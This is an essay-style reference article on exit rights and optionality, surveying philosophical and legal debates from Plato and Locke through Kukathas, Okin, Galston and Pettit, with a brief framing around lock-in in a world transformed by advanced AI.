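# Exit rights and optionality: whether people should keep the ability to leave, switch or live differently in a technologically transformed world

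## What are exit rights and optionality?

An exit right is a person's right to leave a group, a state, a provider or a way of life without anyone stopping or punishing them. Optionality is broader. It is the range of different futures or ways of life that remain available to one person or to humanity as a whole. Political philosophers have written mostly about exit and economists mostly about options. People who think about the long-run effects of artificial intelligence have since taken up both, because if a technology became dominant enough, everyone might be legally free to leave but have no different way of life to move to.

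Exit works differently depending on what a person is leaving. A man who stops attending the church his parents raised him in leaves a community, and its members may mind. Emigrating from a state is the same kind of act on a larger scale. A household that moves its current account to another bank leaves a provider but still uses a bank. A pensioner who gives up her smartphone for a landline leaves a technology. Nobody in particular has to release her, but she depends on what everyone else does, such as whether the doctor's surgery still answers the telephone and whether the bus company still sells paper tickets. People can also be free to change providers within a technology they can't leave. For example, someone can switch easily between phone makers for a lifetime and never be in a position to live without a phone.

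### Where the idea comes from

Plato's *Crito* contains one of the oldest statements of an exit right, made as part of an argument for obedience. Socrates is in prison awaiting execution, and his friend Crito urges him to escape. Socrates imagines the Laws of Athens replying that any Athenian who has come of age and seen how the city works may take his goods and move to a colony or any other city (51d). Whoever stays, they argue, has agreed to obey. They add that Socrates agreed more clearly than most, because in seventy years he left Athens only for military service and one trip to the games at the Isthmus, and at his trial he could have proposed banishment but did not.

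The Laws also insist that they never demanded blind submission, since a citizen always had the choice of "obeying or convincing" them. Social scientists now call this second option voice, which means trying to change an arrangement from within by complaint, protest or vote. The economist Albert Hirschman gave exit and voice their modern names in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what members and customers do when an organisation gets worse.

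John Locke used the freedom to leave for a different purpose, to limit an authority's power. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), he described a church as a voluntary society. Nobody is born a member, he argued, or people would inherit their faith as they inherit land. A person joins in the hope of salvation, and if he later finds the doctrine mistaken or the worship unfit, it should be "as free for him to go out as it was to enter". Locke reasoned that force cannot produce belief, so force is useless to a church. A church may exhort and admonish its members, and at most expel them.

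John Stuart Mill looked beyond the freedom to leave to the variety of lives people could choose. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that while people remain imperfect there should be "different experiments of living", so that anyone who wishes can try a way of life and show in practice what it is worth. He took from the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt the view that human development requires "freedom, and a variety of situations". Variety matters because even people whom nobody restrains have little to experiment with if everyone around them lives alike.

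Mill tested the principle on the Mormons, whose polygamy he thought a violation of liberty. They had left the regions that would not tolerate them and settled in a desert. He concluded in *On Liberty* that it would be tyrannical to stop them from living there under their own laws, provided they attacked nobody and allowed "perfect freedom of departure" to the dissatisfied. The right to leave therefore protects members who want out, but it also allows the group to govern strictly those who remain. The legal philosopher Leslie Green opens *Rights of Exit* (1998) with modern examples. Churches, universities, clubs and families impose rules that would be plainly unjust coming from a state, and a member who complains may be told to love it or leave it. Much of the philosophical dispute over exit concerns whether a right to leave can justify such rules.

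Article 13 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) says that everyone may leave any country, including their own, and return to their own. Other articles protect similar freedoms. People may change their religion, and nobody may arbitrarily deny them a change of nationality or compel them to belong to an association. According to Utrecht University's short account of the right to leave, *Article 13*, the Soviet Union, which did not let people travel freely between countries, fiercely opposed the article and then abstained in the vote on it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described a whole society organised around exit, in which communities of every kind coexist under common rules and people move between them.

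### The parts of an exit right

"She has a right to leave" can mean several things. Philosophers usually separate them with a set of distinctions that the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld published in 1919, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* applies those distinctions to joining and leaving. For exit the main parts are these:

- A liberty to go. The person has no duty to stay, so she does no wrong by leaving.
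- A claim not to be stopped. Other people have a duty to let her leave, and some of them, the police for instance, may have a duty to protect her while she does.
- A power to end her obligations. By resigning, divorcing or renouncing her membership she changes what she owes and what others owe her.

Any of these can exist without the others. A prisoner of war has a liberty to escape but no claim, because he does nothing wrong by trying and his guards do nothing wrong by trying to stop him. A father who abandons his family may well have a duty to stay, but nobody may lock him in the house, so he has a claim without a liberty. This is possible because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a claim-right can protect a person's conduct even when the conduct is morally wrong.

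The power to end obligations is the part of exit rights people most often forget, and Locke's theory shows what happens without it. He was far less generous about leaving states than about leaving churches. Green explains that in Locke's *Two Treatises of Government*, someone who has consented to a government only tacitly, by enjoying its benefits, must obey the law as long as he enjoys them. He can give up his land and join another commonwealth, or help found a new one in an empty place. Someone who has consented expressly stays bound until the government dissolves, even if he moves to the other side of the world. A right to change one's nationality therefore adds something to a right to cross the border, because leaving a country may not by itself end a person's obligations to it.

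Hardly anyone thinks the power to leave should be unlimited. Larry Alexander, in *What is Freedom of Association, and What is its Denial?* (2008), counts the liberty to end relationships as part of freedom of association, except where a person has voluntarily taken on an obligation to continue the relationship. That exception can cover marriages, enlistments and fixed-term contracts. Divorce law reflects it, since a spouse can end the marriage but may still have duties to the former partner, especially one who is raising their children. The limit makes sense because nobody could make a promise worth relying on if people could shed every obligation by leaving. The practical argument is therefore about which obligations continue after someone leaves, and for how long.

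Hohfeld's scheme has one more element that bears on exit, the immunity. A person has an immunity when others lack the power to change her rights or duties. Once a child grows up, for example, her parents can no longer decide whom she associates with. A member of a sect needs a similar immunity, so that the elders cannot vote to make membership permanent. Without it, they could take away her right to leave whenever they chose.

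### Leaving, arriving, living differently and coming back

Even a complete exit right covers only the departure. In ordinary talk, people conflate four things when they say someone is "free to leave": permission to go, a place that will admit that person, the existence of a different way of life, and the ability to come back.

Socrates' position in the *Crito* shows that being free to leave doesn't guarantee having anywhere one would want to live. The Laws of Athens remind him that he was always at liberty to go, then ask where he would go now, as a fugitive. Thebes and Megara are well governed, and for that reason would receive him as an enemy of law. In disorderly Thessaly, Crito's friends would gladly take him in and enjoy the story of his escape in a goatskin, but in Plato's telling he would live there as everyone's flatterer and servant. If he took his children along, they would lose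 their Athenian citizenship.

International law has the same gap between leaving and arriving. The United Nations declaration gives everyone a right to leave any country and to seek asylum from persecution, but no general right to enter a country other than their own. Someone who wants to move because they are poor, or would prefer to live elsewhere, therefore has no right to enter the country they want to move to. Private associations work in much the same way, because each group's right to exclude people limits where others can go if they leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that freedom of association includes no positive right to associate with anyone, and that it does little for a person whom every group turns away.

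Admission elsewhere still does not guarantee a different life, because permission alone cannot create Humboldt's variety of situations. The encyclopedia cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's point that a citizen with enough money to leave her state can only move to another one. Similarly, a worker may be able to choose among forty employers, but they may all use the same scheduling software and the same contract. The philosopher Valerie Soon, whom the encyclopedia also cites, argues that people sorted into homogeneous surroundings lack freedom of association within them, even if they can mix freely, because they have no different kinds of people to associate with.

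The ability to return gets the least attention, although Article 13 mentions it in the same sentence as the right to leave. Few other exits come with a guarantee of return. A farmer who sells his land to try living in the city may find ten years later that he cannot afford to buy it back, and a surgeon who stops operating loses the skill. People who can return are able to try another life and learn from it, much as Mill hoped. Without that option they have to be right the first time, so a cautious person will probably stay.

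Laws mostly deal with permission to leave. Writers call permission alone "formal exit", while realistic exit also requires knowledge, means and somewhere to go.

### Options for one person and options for everyone

Optionality can be personal, meaning the range of lives one individual could still take up, or collective, meaning the range of futures humanity could still reach. The two don't always rise or fall together. When the last speakers of a language die, a way of living is lost for good, though hardly anyone still alive has fewer choices than before. A worldwide ban on an irreversible step, such as releasing an organism that nobody could recall, would keep more futures open for humanity by taking an option away from the individuals who wanted to go ahead.

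The opposite of collective optionality is lock-in, a state that has become very hard or impossible to reverse. Economists also use the word on a smaller scale, for a customer who cannot afford to change supplier. That customer can still see other people using something else, but a lock-in that covered everyone would leave no outside example to compare with.

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how the two senses lead to different political programmes. It groups visions of life after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, into clusters. Adherents of one cluster, liberal pluralism, hold that nobody, however wise, may impose a utopia on others. They rely on exit rights to enforce this, since people who can leave are hard to trap. Advocates of another cluster,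 "waypoint" futures, think humanity knows too little about what is good to make permanent choices yet, so it should keep its options open while it learns. Both camps oppose lock-in, but the freedom to leave could be a permanent commitment for pluralists, while waypoint advocates want open options for a transitional period and leave undecided whether humanity should eventually converge on one way of living.

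The prospect of a technologically transformed world motivates both programmes. In such a world, a single technological order would supply most of the work, services and security that people depend on. The usual candidate is advanced AI, meaning AI able to do most or all of the work that institutions now need people for. Several companies and governments might run this order in competition with each other. People could then switch providers but not leave the order itself, much as phone users can change makers but cannot do without a phone. Unlike a phone, though, the order would also provide their jobs, medical care and policing.

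Even people who want to build on exit have not settled whether it could mean much under those conditions. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* lists assumptions that liberal pluralism needs, including that exit can remain meaningful when some parties are vastly more capable than others, and that there will be enough room and resources for people to have somewhere to go. It also counts enforcing exit rights as a major unsolved problem. Judging such hopes requires knowing what makes an exit real beyond the permission to use it, why the ability to leave matters when most people stay where they are most of the time, and what could end that ability, for one person or for everybody at once.

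## When is a person really free to leave?

Philosophers have debated this question mostly with religious and cultural communities in mind. People are usually born into these communities, which may govern their schooling, marriage, work and dress. Most don't lock anyone in. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks this formal freedom to leave is enough, and that outsiders who try to provide more are the greater danger. The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that a formal right to leave is least useful to the people who most need to get away, many of them women and girls.

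Kukathas starts from freedom of association. If people may live together under whatever rules they accept, they must also be free to stop. *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006) shows how much his theory depends on this freedom to leave. For Kukathas, it is the individual's only fundamental right, and every other right either derives from it or is granted by the community. It holds even where the community refuses to recognise it. A person who wants to leave may do so, even if she has never thought critically about her upbringing. Kukathas pictures society as an archipelago of self-governing communities, which must let people leave but need not value freedom.

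Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, denies that cultural rights exist. In his view, communities should get no subsidies to keep a language or custom alive, and nobody may use culture to excuse breaking the law or a contract. He thinks British courts were right to annul marriages that young people in immigrant communities had entered under duress. But he also thinks the state may not intervene in a community to make it more liberal. The leaders' authority is legitimate as long as members acquiesce in it, and members who stop acquiescing can leave.

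Okin challenged the exit argument in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She argued that in many communities, schooling, marriage and upbringing make it harder for girls to leave than for their brothers. Girls get less education, marry younger, have less say in whom they marry, and grow up hearing that their wishes count for less. These disadvantages compound. A woman who left school at thirteen and has three children by twenty-two has no qualifications, no savings and no free time to look for a job. Her brother has the same right to leave but a much better chance of using it. Okin added that such women may not see leaving as "a desirable or even an imaginable option" (quoted in Phillips, *Multiculturalism without Culture*, 2007).

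Okin still supported the exit right. Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, quotes her insisting that any liberal defence of group rights must let the right to leave override them. But she argued that people must be able to use that right, and she was willing to have the state act against practices that harm women, by education if possible and by punishment if necessary.

### Who should help, and at what risk

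Kukathas concedes most of Okin's facts, including that elites usually dominate their groups, that members may acquiesce because of how their elders raised them, and that families bully daughters into marriage. He disagrees about the remedy. Correcting an imbalance of power inside a group requires someone outside it with greater power, and he sees little reason to expect that person to use it for the weak. Men who can gain control of a village council are also better placed than their victims to gain control of a ministry. If officials disregard what a woman says she wants because her upbringing shaped it, they deny her a say, as her upbringing already did. Some cases are also beyond the reach of any law, such as that of a bride who marries a man she doesn't want because she sincerely believes it is her duty, and who therefore appears to everyone to have chosen the marriage.

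His main historical example is Australia, where officials took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their families and placed them in white foster homes. The officials mostly meant well, thinking they were sparing the children stigma and giving them an education. The practice traumatised both the children and their parents, and began to end only in the 1970s. This is strong evidence against taking children away by force. It is much weaker evidence against requiring every child to learn to read the national language, or against publicly funding women's refuges, and measures like those can satisfy Okin's argument.

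Other writers also worry about who does the helping. Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression*, distinguishes oppressed groups from other groups. He thinks arguing that Israel should reduce the power of Jewish religious leaders over Jewish marriages is very different from having a mostly Jewish legislature rewrite the family law of Muslims. Miriam Zucker, in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022), points out that minority women have many reasons to refuse a liberation that sends their relatives to prison. Such a woman may want the mistreatment to stop but not want to leave or call the police.

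Kukathas (2012) returned to Okin's challenge in *Exit, freedom, and gender*. According to the summary of the chapter in *Claves para superar las deficiencias del principio de salida simple*, a critical Chilean law thesis by Martínez Vera (2013), Kukathas defends a principle of "simple exit" with the state as a last resort. He reverses Okin's point, arguing that the worse a woman's situation is, the more reason she has to leave. He thinks reform should come from the affected women within the group, and that the wider society should give those who leave room to live as they like. He admits that this will not satisfy everyone, but thinks no rival proposal would either.

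People can have a reason to leave without having the means, which is a problem for the incentive argument. In a famine, people have an excellent reason to buy food but have often lost the money to buy it. Kukathas does have some evidence. Phillips quotes his remark that Amish elders rarely defect and that members of political elites don't fill the world's refugee camps, so plenty of poor and powerless people evidently do get out. But the camps contain only people who got out, so they don't show how many others wanted to leave and couldn't. The chapter also opens with a quotation suggesting that affection can hold back someone who has an incentive to leave. In a letter of 1899, the Javanese writer Raden Adjeng Kartini says that she could break the old traditions if it were not for her love for those who gave her life.

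### When leaving costs a great deal

Kukathas has a more basic reply: a person can be free to make a choice however much they would lose by making it. He imagines someone offering him a billion dollars to stay on as a chief executive when he would like to become a professor. Leaving would be enormously expensive, but it would be odd to call him unfree to leave. Phillips answers that the example works partly because he would be giving up money, which people can have more or less of. A young woman who will lose her sense of herself as a good daughter is giving up something of a different kind. The two cases also differ because the executive who resigns still has everything he had before the offer, while the daughter ends up with less than she started with. Most people would call the billion an offer, but would call it a threat if parents told their child that she would never see them again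 if she left.

Phillips prefers to treat realistic exit as a matter of degree, and she points out that British judges moved towards a similar view in cases about forced marriage. In *Singh v. Singh* (1971), a seventeen-year-old Sikh girl had gone through a civil ceremony with a man she had never met, then refused to have anything to do with him. The court would not annul the marriage because nobody had threatened her "life, limb, or liberty". Twelve years later, in *Hirani v. Hirani*, the Court of Appeal asked whether pressure of any kind had overborne the mind of a nineteen-year-old who depended on her parents. A Scottish judge then annulled the marriage of a thirty-year-old man who lived apart from his family and earned his own money, because they had made him believe that his refusals to marry had killed his father. These cases concern entering a marriage, not leaving a community, but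 the later rulings accepted that a person can lack a free choice even when nobody physically forces them.

Leslie Green raises a different objection in *Rights of Exit*. Citizens can leave their state, but few people think this entitles a government to treat those who stay however it likes. Green therefore asks whether leaving a social group is so much less risky than leaving a state that the group's members need no rights except exit. For many people it isn't. An engineer who emigrates with her husband and children may give up less than a woman who stays in the same town but loses her church, her job and her parents at once. If leaving means losing that much, members also need some protection while they stay.

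"Love it or leave it" also assumes that everyone knows the group's rules. Green cites the legal theorist Denise Réaume, who argues that the standards of most all-embracing groups are rather vague, which gives members room to dissent. He mentions a Canadian dispute over women who had lost their Indian status by marrying outsiders. There was some evidence that the exclusion came from the government's Indian Act and not from traditional custom, so if a band's leaders told such a woman to accept the rule or leave, she may have had the better claim to the tradition.

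### Which costs a group may impose

Every real community is costly to leave, because leaving means losing whatever made membership worth having. The political philosopher Brian Barry therefore tried to separate the costs that a group may fairly impose from those it may not. Phillips sets out the classification he gave in *Culture and Equality* (2001):

- Intrinsic costs are part of losing membership itself. Barry's example is excommunication. A devout Catholic may suffer terribly from it, but a church has to be able to decide which beliefs are compatible with belonging to it.
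- Associative costs come from other people using their own freedom. Former friends may refuse to speak to someone who has lapsed, and parents may cut off a daughter who marries outside the faith. No liberal state could compel them to do otherwise.
- External costs go beyond both. If an employer sacks a worker for leaving the church, or the congregation boycotts his shop until it fails, the state may step in. It can forbid the sacking, unless the job really needs a believer, and it can make the church pay compensation.

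On this view, a group may impose intrinsic and associative costs on people who leave, but not external ones. These costs are easier to tell apart in a city than in a village. If all of a shopkeeper's customers belong to the church he left, their individual decisions to exercise their freedom to shop elsewhere will ruin him as surely as an organised boycott.

Phillips has a deeper criticism. Barry held that membership is voluntary when the costs of exit are not excessive, but he judged excess by what would be fair, and a fair cost can still keep someone in. The Catholic who fears for her soul faces only an intrinsic cost, which no one has wronged her by imposing, yet she may be no more able to leave than a woman whose employer threatens to dismiss her. Barry's list is useful for deciding what a court should order, but not for deciding whether a particular person could leave.

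The Supreme Court of Canada's 1970 decision in *Hofer v. Hofer* shows how difficult the classification can be. The Hutterites are an Anabaptist people who farm in colonies and own everything in common. Several brothers in a Manitoba colony (four by Phillips's count, two by Green's) converted to another church, and the colony expelled them. They sued for a share of the assets their work had helped build. The court refused, upholding the group's religious autonomy. Justice Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to change one's religion, which a church cannot take away through its property rules.

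The colony practiced its faith through common ownership, so it saw losing the property as an intrinsic cost of leaving, but to a man of forty with no savings and no house it looked much more like an external one. Political theorists have mostly sided with the brothers. Phillips reports that Barry would make the colony pay members it expels, though apparently not those who leave voluntarily, and that Jeff Spinner-Halev suggests an exit fund of perhaps a few thousand dollars per person. Even Kukathas grants that leavers have some claim, though he can't see how to quantify it. A modest fixed sum seems the most workable of these ideas, because paying each leaver a few months' rent would not force the colony to sell its land. If every leaver could take a full share, a few departures might force a sale, and the people who wanted to stay would lose their way of life.

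### What the person leaving needs

William Galston, a political theorist far more protective of traditional communities than Okin, approached the problem from the side of the person who leaves. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002) he named four conditions for a meaningful right of exit:

- Knowledge: she is aware that there are other ways to live.
- Capacity: she is able to assess those alternatives if she comes to want to.
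- Psychological freedom: nobody has brainwashed her or put her under comparable coercive pressure.
- Fitness: she could take part effectively in at least some other way of life.

Both lists can be tried on a case from Phillips, who describes women who had married against their will and then come to Britain as their husbands' dependants. Under the British rules of 2007, such a wife could not claim most public funds until she had permission to stay indefinitely. She had to wait at least two years for that, and her husband had to apply for it, which some husbands didn't do. A woman who could prove domestic violence could get permission sooner, but the standard of proof was high and she still had no public funds while she waited. Many of these wives spoke little English and knew nobody outside the husband's family.

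In Barry's terms, losing her standing as a wife and daughter-in-law is an intrinsic cost of ending the marriage. Her relatives may never speak to her again, which is an associative cost that no government can remove. The threat of destitution and deportation is an external cost, and here it comes from the immigration rules rather than from her community. The state could have reduced that threat by changing those rules, without interfering in anyone's culture. This poses a difficulty for both Kukathas and Okin. Kukathas's warning about state power is apt, but the remedy here is for the state to be more generous rather than to withdraw.

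She probably meets Galston's capacity condition. Phillips finds no evidence that people in forced marriages cannot imagine another life, and says they know perfectly well that they are under pressure. She is less likely to meet the knowledge condition, because she may never have heard of refuges or of the domestic violence rule. Her husband's control over her right to remain in the country is the kind of pressure that the psychological condition excludes. She is least likely to meet the fitness condition, because she would have to find work in a language she barely speaks. Even if she met all four conditions and left, she might go back. The government's Forced Marriage Unit described people who reached safe accommodation but returned to their families because they were lonely. Some contacted the unit a second or third time when the pressure resumed.

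This kind of loneliness is why Ben-Porath wants governments to put more effort into what she calls entrance paths, policies that help people who leave an enclosed community find work, company and a place in civic life, much as a country might help documented immigrants. Her example is the "lost boys" of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. Some of these young men left by choice, and the leader sent others away because polygamy required fewer men than women. Many ended up unemployed or abusing drugs. Ben-Porath adds that boys still in the sect may see what happened to their friends and decide to stay. An entrance path would help both groups without anyone having to enter the sect's compound.

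### People who never chose to join

Ben-Porath designs these policies for adults, and children are harder to provide for. Kukathas bases a group's authority on its members' acquiescence and their freedom to leave, but a six-year-old has not acquiesced and has nowhere to go. Someone else has to decide what she will learn, and that decision will determine much of her freedom to leave as an adult.

The United States Supreme Court faced this question in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three Amish fathers were fined for keeping their children, aged fourteen and fifteen, out of school after the eighth grade. The court ruled for the fathers on religious freedom grounds. Chief Justice Burger thought that two more years of school would add little for a child preparing for Amish life, and that employers would value Amish habits of hard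 work if the child ever left. Phillips is less confident. She thinks it reasonable to assume that young Amish people are badly equipped to find work elsewhere, because they finish school with no formal qualifications and their communities live largely by farming.

Justice Douglas dissented in part because his colleagues had weighed the parents' wishes against the state's and left out the children's. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that her own religious beliefs were against high school. Douglas accepted the result in her case and wanted the lower court to hear from the other two. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and would have to break with the Amish tradition to become one. Hearing from them would at least have shown whether they objected. But a fourteen-year-old testifying in front of her parents about the only life she has known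 falls well short of Galston's knowledge and psychological conditions, so a "no" to high school would be hard to interpret.

Defenders of the Amish often point out that their young people can leave but mostly don't. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College, which keeps the standard population counts, estimates that 85 per cent or more of children raised Amish join the church as adults. In the 1990s, Spinner-Halev used a figure of about 20 per cent leaving. Barry accused him of treating that figure as both high enough to show that the Amish can cope outside and low enough that nobody need worry how well their schools prepare them for it.

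A retention rate depends on both how many people want to leave and how many of those manage it, so it can't show by itself whether people are free to go. Suppose that 15 in every 100 leave. If only 15 wanted to, everyone who wished to go has gone. If 60 wanted to, three-quarters of them are stuck. Retention is 85 per cent either way. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher would have to ask people who stayed whether they had ever wanted to leave and what stopped them. Even then, someone who had never heard of an alternative would truthfully say that she had never wanted to leave. Freedom to leave also depends on when people make the decision. The Amish baptise people as young adults and shun those who leave after baptism. Leaving therefore carries the smallest social penalty in the late teens and early twenties, when a person has an eighth-grade education and hardly any money of her own.

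A more recent lawsuit shows how inadequate schooling can hurt people who leave anyway. Yochonon Lowen and Clara Wasserstein grew up among the Tash, an insular Hasidic community in Boisbriand, north of Montreal, and went to its private schools in the 1980s and early 1990s. CKPG Today's *Ex-Hasidic couple lose case against Quebec government over inadequate education* (2020) reports that Lowen testified he had never heard of science and could not read or write English or French when he graduated. The couple left in 2010 and sued the province and several schools five years later. The Forward's *Quebec court rejects ex-Hasidic couple’s suit over lack of secular education* reports that they had struggled financially but asked for no damages. They wanted a declaration that would make Quebec enforce its own standards.

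On 3 December 2020 Justice Martin Castonguay of the Quebec Superior Court dismissed the action. He agreed that the couple, like all the children in their community at the time, had not received the education they were legally entitled to. But he refused the declaration because, Global News reported, he found the problems had already been addressed. Hasidic parents could now register their children as homeschoolers with local school boards, which made sure they had additional secular lessons, and he considered this programme a success. The Forward noted that the press account it relied on did not explain how he had measured its success. TJL's *Illegal hasidic schools*, a page by the couple's lawyers, records that he also criticised Tash leaders for resisting the government's efforts. TJL lists the litigation as completed.

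Lowen was formally free to leave and did, so on Kukathas's account he was completely free. By Galston's standard, he did not meet the fitness condition on the day he left, because of decisions other people had made when he was a boy. Entrance paths such as free language classes would have helped him, but they would not have made up for the ten years in which other boys learn to read French and do fractions.

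Ben-Porath objects to starting earlier because schools that set out to make children autonomous may dissolve the communities those children come from, harming everyone who would have been happy there. Galston also opposes such schooling, although his own conditions seem to require a fair amount of education. We can avoid some of this conflict by separating the skills a child would need outside from lessons in questioning her upbringing. A boy can learn French, arithmetic and some biology without being asked to doubt the Torah, and with these he could at least look for a job in Montreal. Teaching him how other people live, which Galston's knowledge condition also requires, is harder to do without unsettling what his parents have taught him. Parents in more enclosed communities will be more likely to see even a plain description of life outside as an invitation to leave.

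## Is the ability to leave valuable if nobody uses it?

If every child in an enclosed community learned how people live outside it, gained the skills to join them, and stayed anyway, a sceptic could reasonably ask what purpose the schooling and the right to leave had served.

John Locke described a simple version of this problem in *Of Power*, a chapter of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he longs to see and speak with. The man wakes, is glad of the company and has no wish to go. Locke thought nobody would doubt that he stays voluntarily. But Locke held that the man is not at liberty, because liberty is the power to act or not act as one prefers, and he could not leave if he preferred to.

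Locke was defining liberty here, not assessing its value. To assess its value, we can compare the man in the locked room with a neighbour who has the same conversation with an equally dear friend in an unlocked room. Nobody tries either door. Someone unlocks the first man's door before he thinks of leaving, and both men go home happy. Philosophers have given several accounts of what, if anything, the man in the locked room lacked. Some of these accounts depend on whether the latch had jammed or the host had locked the door and kept the key.

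### Having enough to choose from

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that people are autonomous, or part authors of their own lives, only if they have an adequate range of options. He gave two examples of people who lack one. The Man in the Pit has fallen into a hole where he will spend the rest of his life. He has enough food and after a while doesn't suffer, but he can decide only such things as whether to eat now or a little later and whether to scratch his ear. The Hounded Woman shares a small desert island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her choices are momentous, since a wrong one would kill her, but she can't do or even think about anything except staying alive. Raz concluded that people need both small and large choices, and that at least some of the large ones must not be forced on them by necessity.

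Both of these people are in a wretched position, so their cases don't show that a contented person needs options. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, considers someone who has exactly the life she wants but did not choose it and could not have changed it. He thinks her life is still deficient in one respect, because she has no control over it. He also describes a person who weighs several options, picks the best, and then discovers that it was the only one she had. She would have chosen it anyway, but she now judges that her choice lacked something significant. Locke's visitor might well feel the same if his host told him the next morning that the door had been locked.

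How much the man in the locked room loses would depend on how long he is locked in. After one evening, he would still have his job, his family and all his other plans. After thirty years, he would be much like the Man in the Pit, except that he would have company. Raz's argument therefore supports a right to leave places that are too narrow to live a whole life in. It gives less support to a right to leave large and comfortable places. *The Right to Emigrate* (Sharp, 2023) discusses the political philosopher David Miller's claim that people are entitled to an adequate range of options but not to the best possible range. If Miller is right, a big, well-resourced country could stop people from leaving and still give everyone enough options. Yet most people think it would be deeply wrong for Norway to forbid Norwegians to emigrate.

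Raz also held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue good things, so bad options add nothing to its value. This matters for exit because the elders of a strict community usually believe that life outside is bad. If they and Raz were both right, the elders could stop members from leaving without depriving them of anything valuable. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that his claim is too strong. Wall agrees at least in part, since he thinks some people's range of options can be inadequate unless it includes some immoral ones.

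### What it means to stay

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pointed out that a person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but the person who is fasting could eat. Although the food she refuses doesn't nourish her, she could not be fasting without the option to eat it. Sen concluded that an account of how someone's life is going is incomplete if it leaves out what else she could have done.

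The option to leave can benefit people even while they don't use it, because it gives meaning to their staying. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that people express what they care about through their choices, from careers to the colour of their curtains. They can do this only if they could have rejected what they chose. A wife who could easily divorce her husband shows him something about what she values by staying. If the law forbade divorce, he would find it much harder to know why she stayed.

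Locke's visitor is a difficult case for this argument because he doesn't know he is locked in. If he thinks of going home but stays because his friend matters more to him than a night's sleep, he seems to express his friendship as well as a man whose door is unlocked. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people can be morally responsible for what they do even if, without knowing it, they had no alternative, and the same is plausibly true of showing affection. If so, people need to believe that they could leave, and a false belief may be enough for an evening. A community could hardly rely on a false belief for long, because the first member who tried to leave would discover the truth.

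### Wanting only what one can have

When Isaiah Berlin republished his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* in 1969, he measured freedom by how many doors are open to a person, how wide they are open and where they lead. Someone who prefers to sit still is no less free, provided the doors are open. The original lecture had come close to defining freedom as being able to do everything one wants. By that definition, a visitor who wants only to stay is free even if he cannot leave. Berlin withdrew the definition because it implied that a person could become free by getting rid of his desires. A slave who trained himself to want only what his master allowed would be as free as anyone.

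In a modern example from Costella, Bob wants to be a doctor, and farming is his second choice. A new government closes every medical school, and Bob eventually comes to prefer farming. If we ask only whether he can have his favourite career, he is as well placed as he was before the ban, which can't be right. Ian Carter, a political philosopher who studies how to measure freedom, told Costella (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, that his father once found freedom defined in an East German dictionary as "the recognition of necessity". When Carter was ten, his father also took him to see the border between the two Germanies, and explained that if he walked across the grass and ignored the order to halt, the soldier in the tower would shoot him.

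Berlin's argument proves that the man in the locked room is unfree, however happy he is, but not that being unfree makes him worse off. A critic could accept Berlin's definition of freedom and reply that happiness matters more. Berlin's argument does rule out treating the members' contentment as evidence that they are free.

Philip Pettit extended the argument in *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011) by asking what follows if the doors have a doorkeeper. A person can't make herself free by adapting her wishes to the doors the keeper leaves open, and Pettit argued that she can't do so by flattering him into opening the others either. However charming she is or kind he is, she can still go only where he lets her. Freedom therefore requires that nobody has unchecked power to shut the doors, a condition Pettit calls non-domination.

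On Pettit's view, it matters a great deal why the door won't open. A visitor shut in by a jammed latch has had bad luck, but a visitor whose host has the key is subject to the host's will, even if the host would open the door the moment anyone asked. The neighbour, whose door does open, is also dominated if the host could lock it at will.

Carter denies that Pettit has found a separate kind of freedom. If the host would probably refuse to open the door, the older liberal view can already count that as a loss of freedom, because the host is likely to prevent something. If the possibility of a refusal is enough, then almost everyone is unfree, because other people could almost always stop us if they chose. Carter thinks that republicans, as Pettit and his allies are known, escape this dilemma only by changing the subject from freedom to a person's standing, meaning what others ought not to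 be permitted to do to her. Even if Carter is right about the word "freedom", standing could be what matters here. A tenant whose landlord can evict her whenever he pleases has grounds for complaint even if he treats her well.

### Leaving and equality

Sharp bases an argument for emigration on that sort of complaint. He argues that people have a claim not to live as one another's inferiors, and that large differences in power threaten to make them so, especially when the differences are hard to escape. Democracy reduces the problem by giving citizens a share of control over their rulers, but even an ideal representative democracy gives legislators and officials far more power than ordinary voters have. The ability to leave is a further remedy because people who leave escape most of that power, and Sharp thinks the option also improves the position of those who stay.

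Sharp supports this by comparing two unequal marriages. In one society, the law bans divorce, people look down on anyone who has separated, and a wife who wants to leave gets no help. In the other, divorce is as easy as such a serious decision can be. The husband has more power in both marriages, and we can suppose neither wife ever leaves. Sharp judges the marriage without an exit to be much worse, though the two differ only in the wives' options. He takes the idea from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who remarks that if a person could leave a slave "contract" at will, it isn't clear in what sense she would be a slave.

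A second thought experiment separates this argument from the ones about having enough options. Suppose Canada justly annexes the United States, and the new government of Greater Canada forbids anyone to emigrate. Canadians can now live in Texas or Hawaii, so they have many more places to go than before. Sharp thinks the ban is in one respect just as bad as the same ban would have been in the old, smaller Canada. It would be less bad if emigration bans were wrong only because of the destinations they remove. I find this persuasive, and the natural explanation is that people object to being confined by a particular authority, however much room it gives them.

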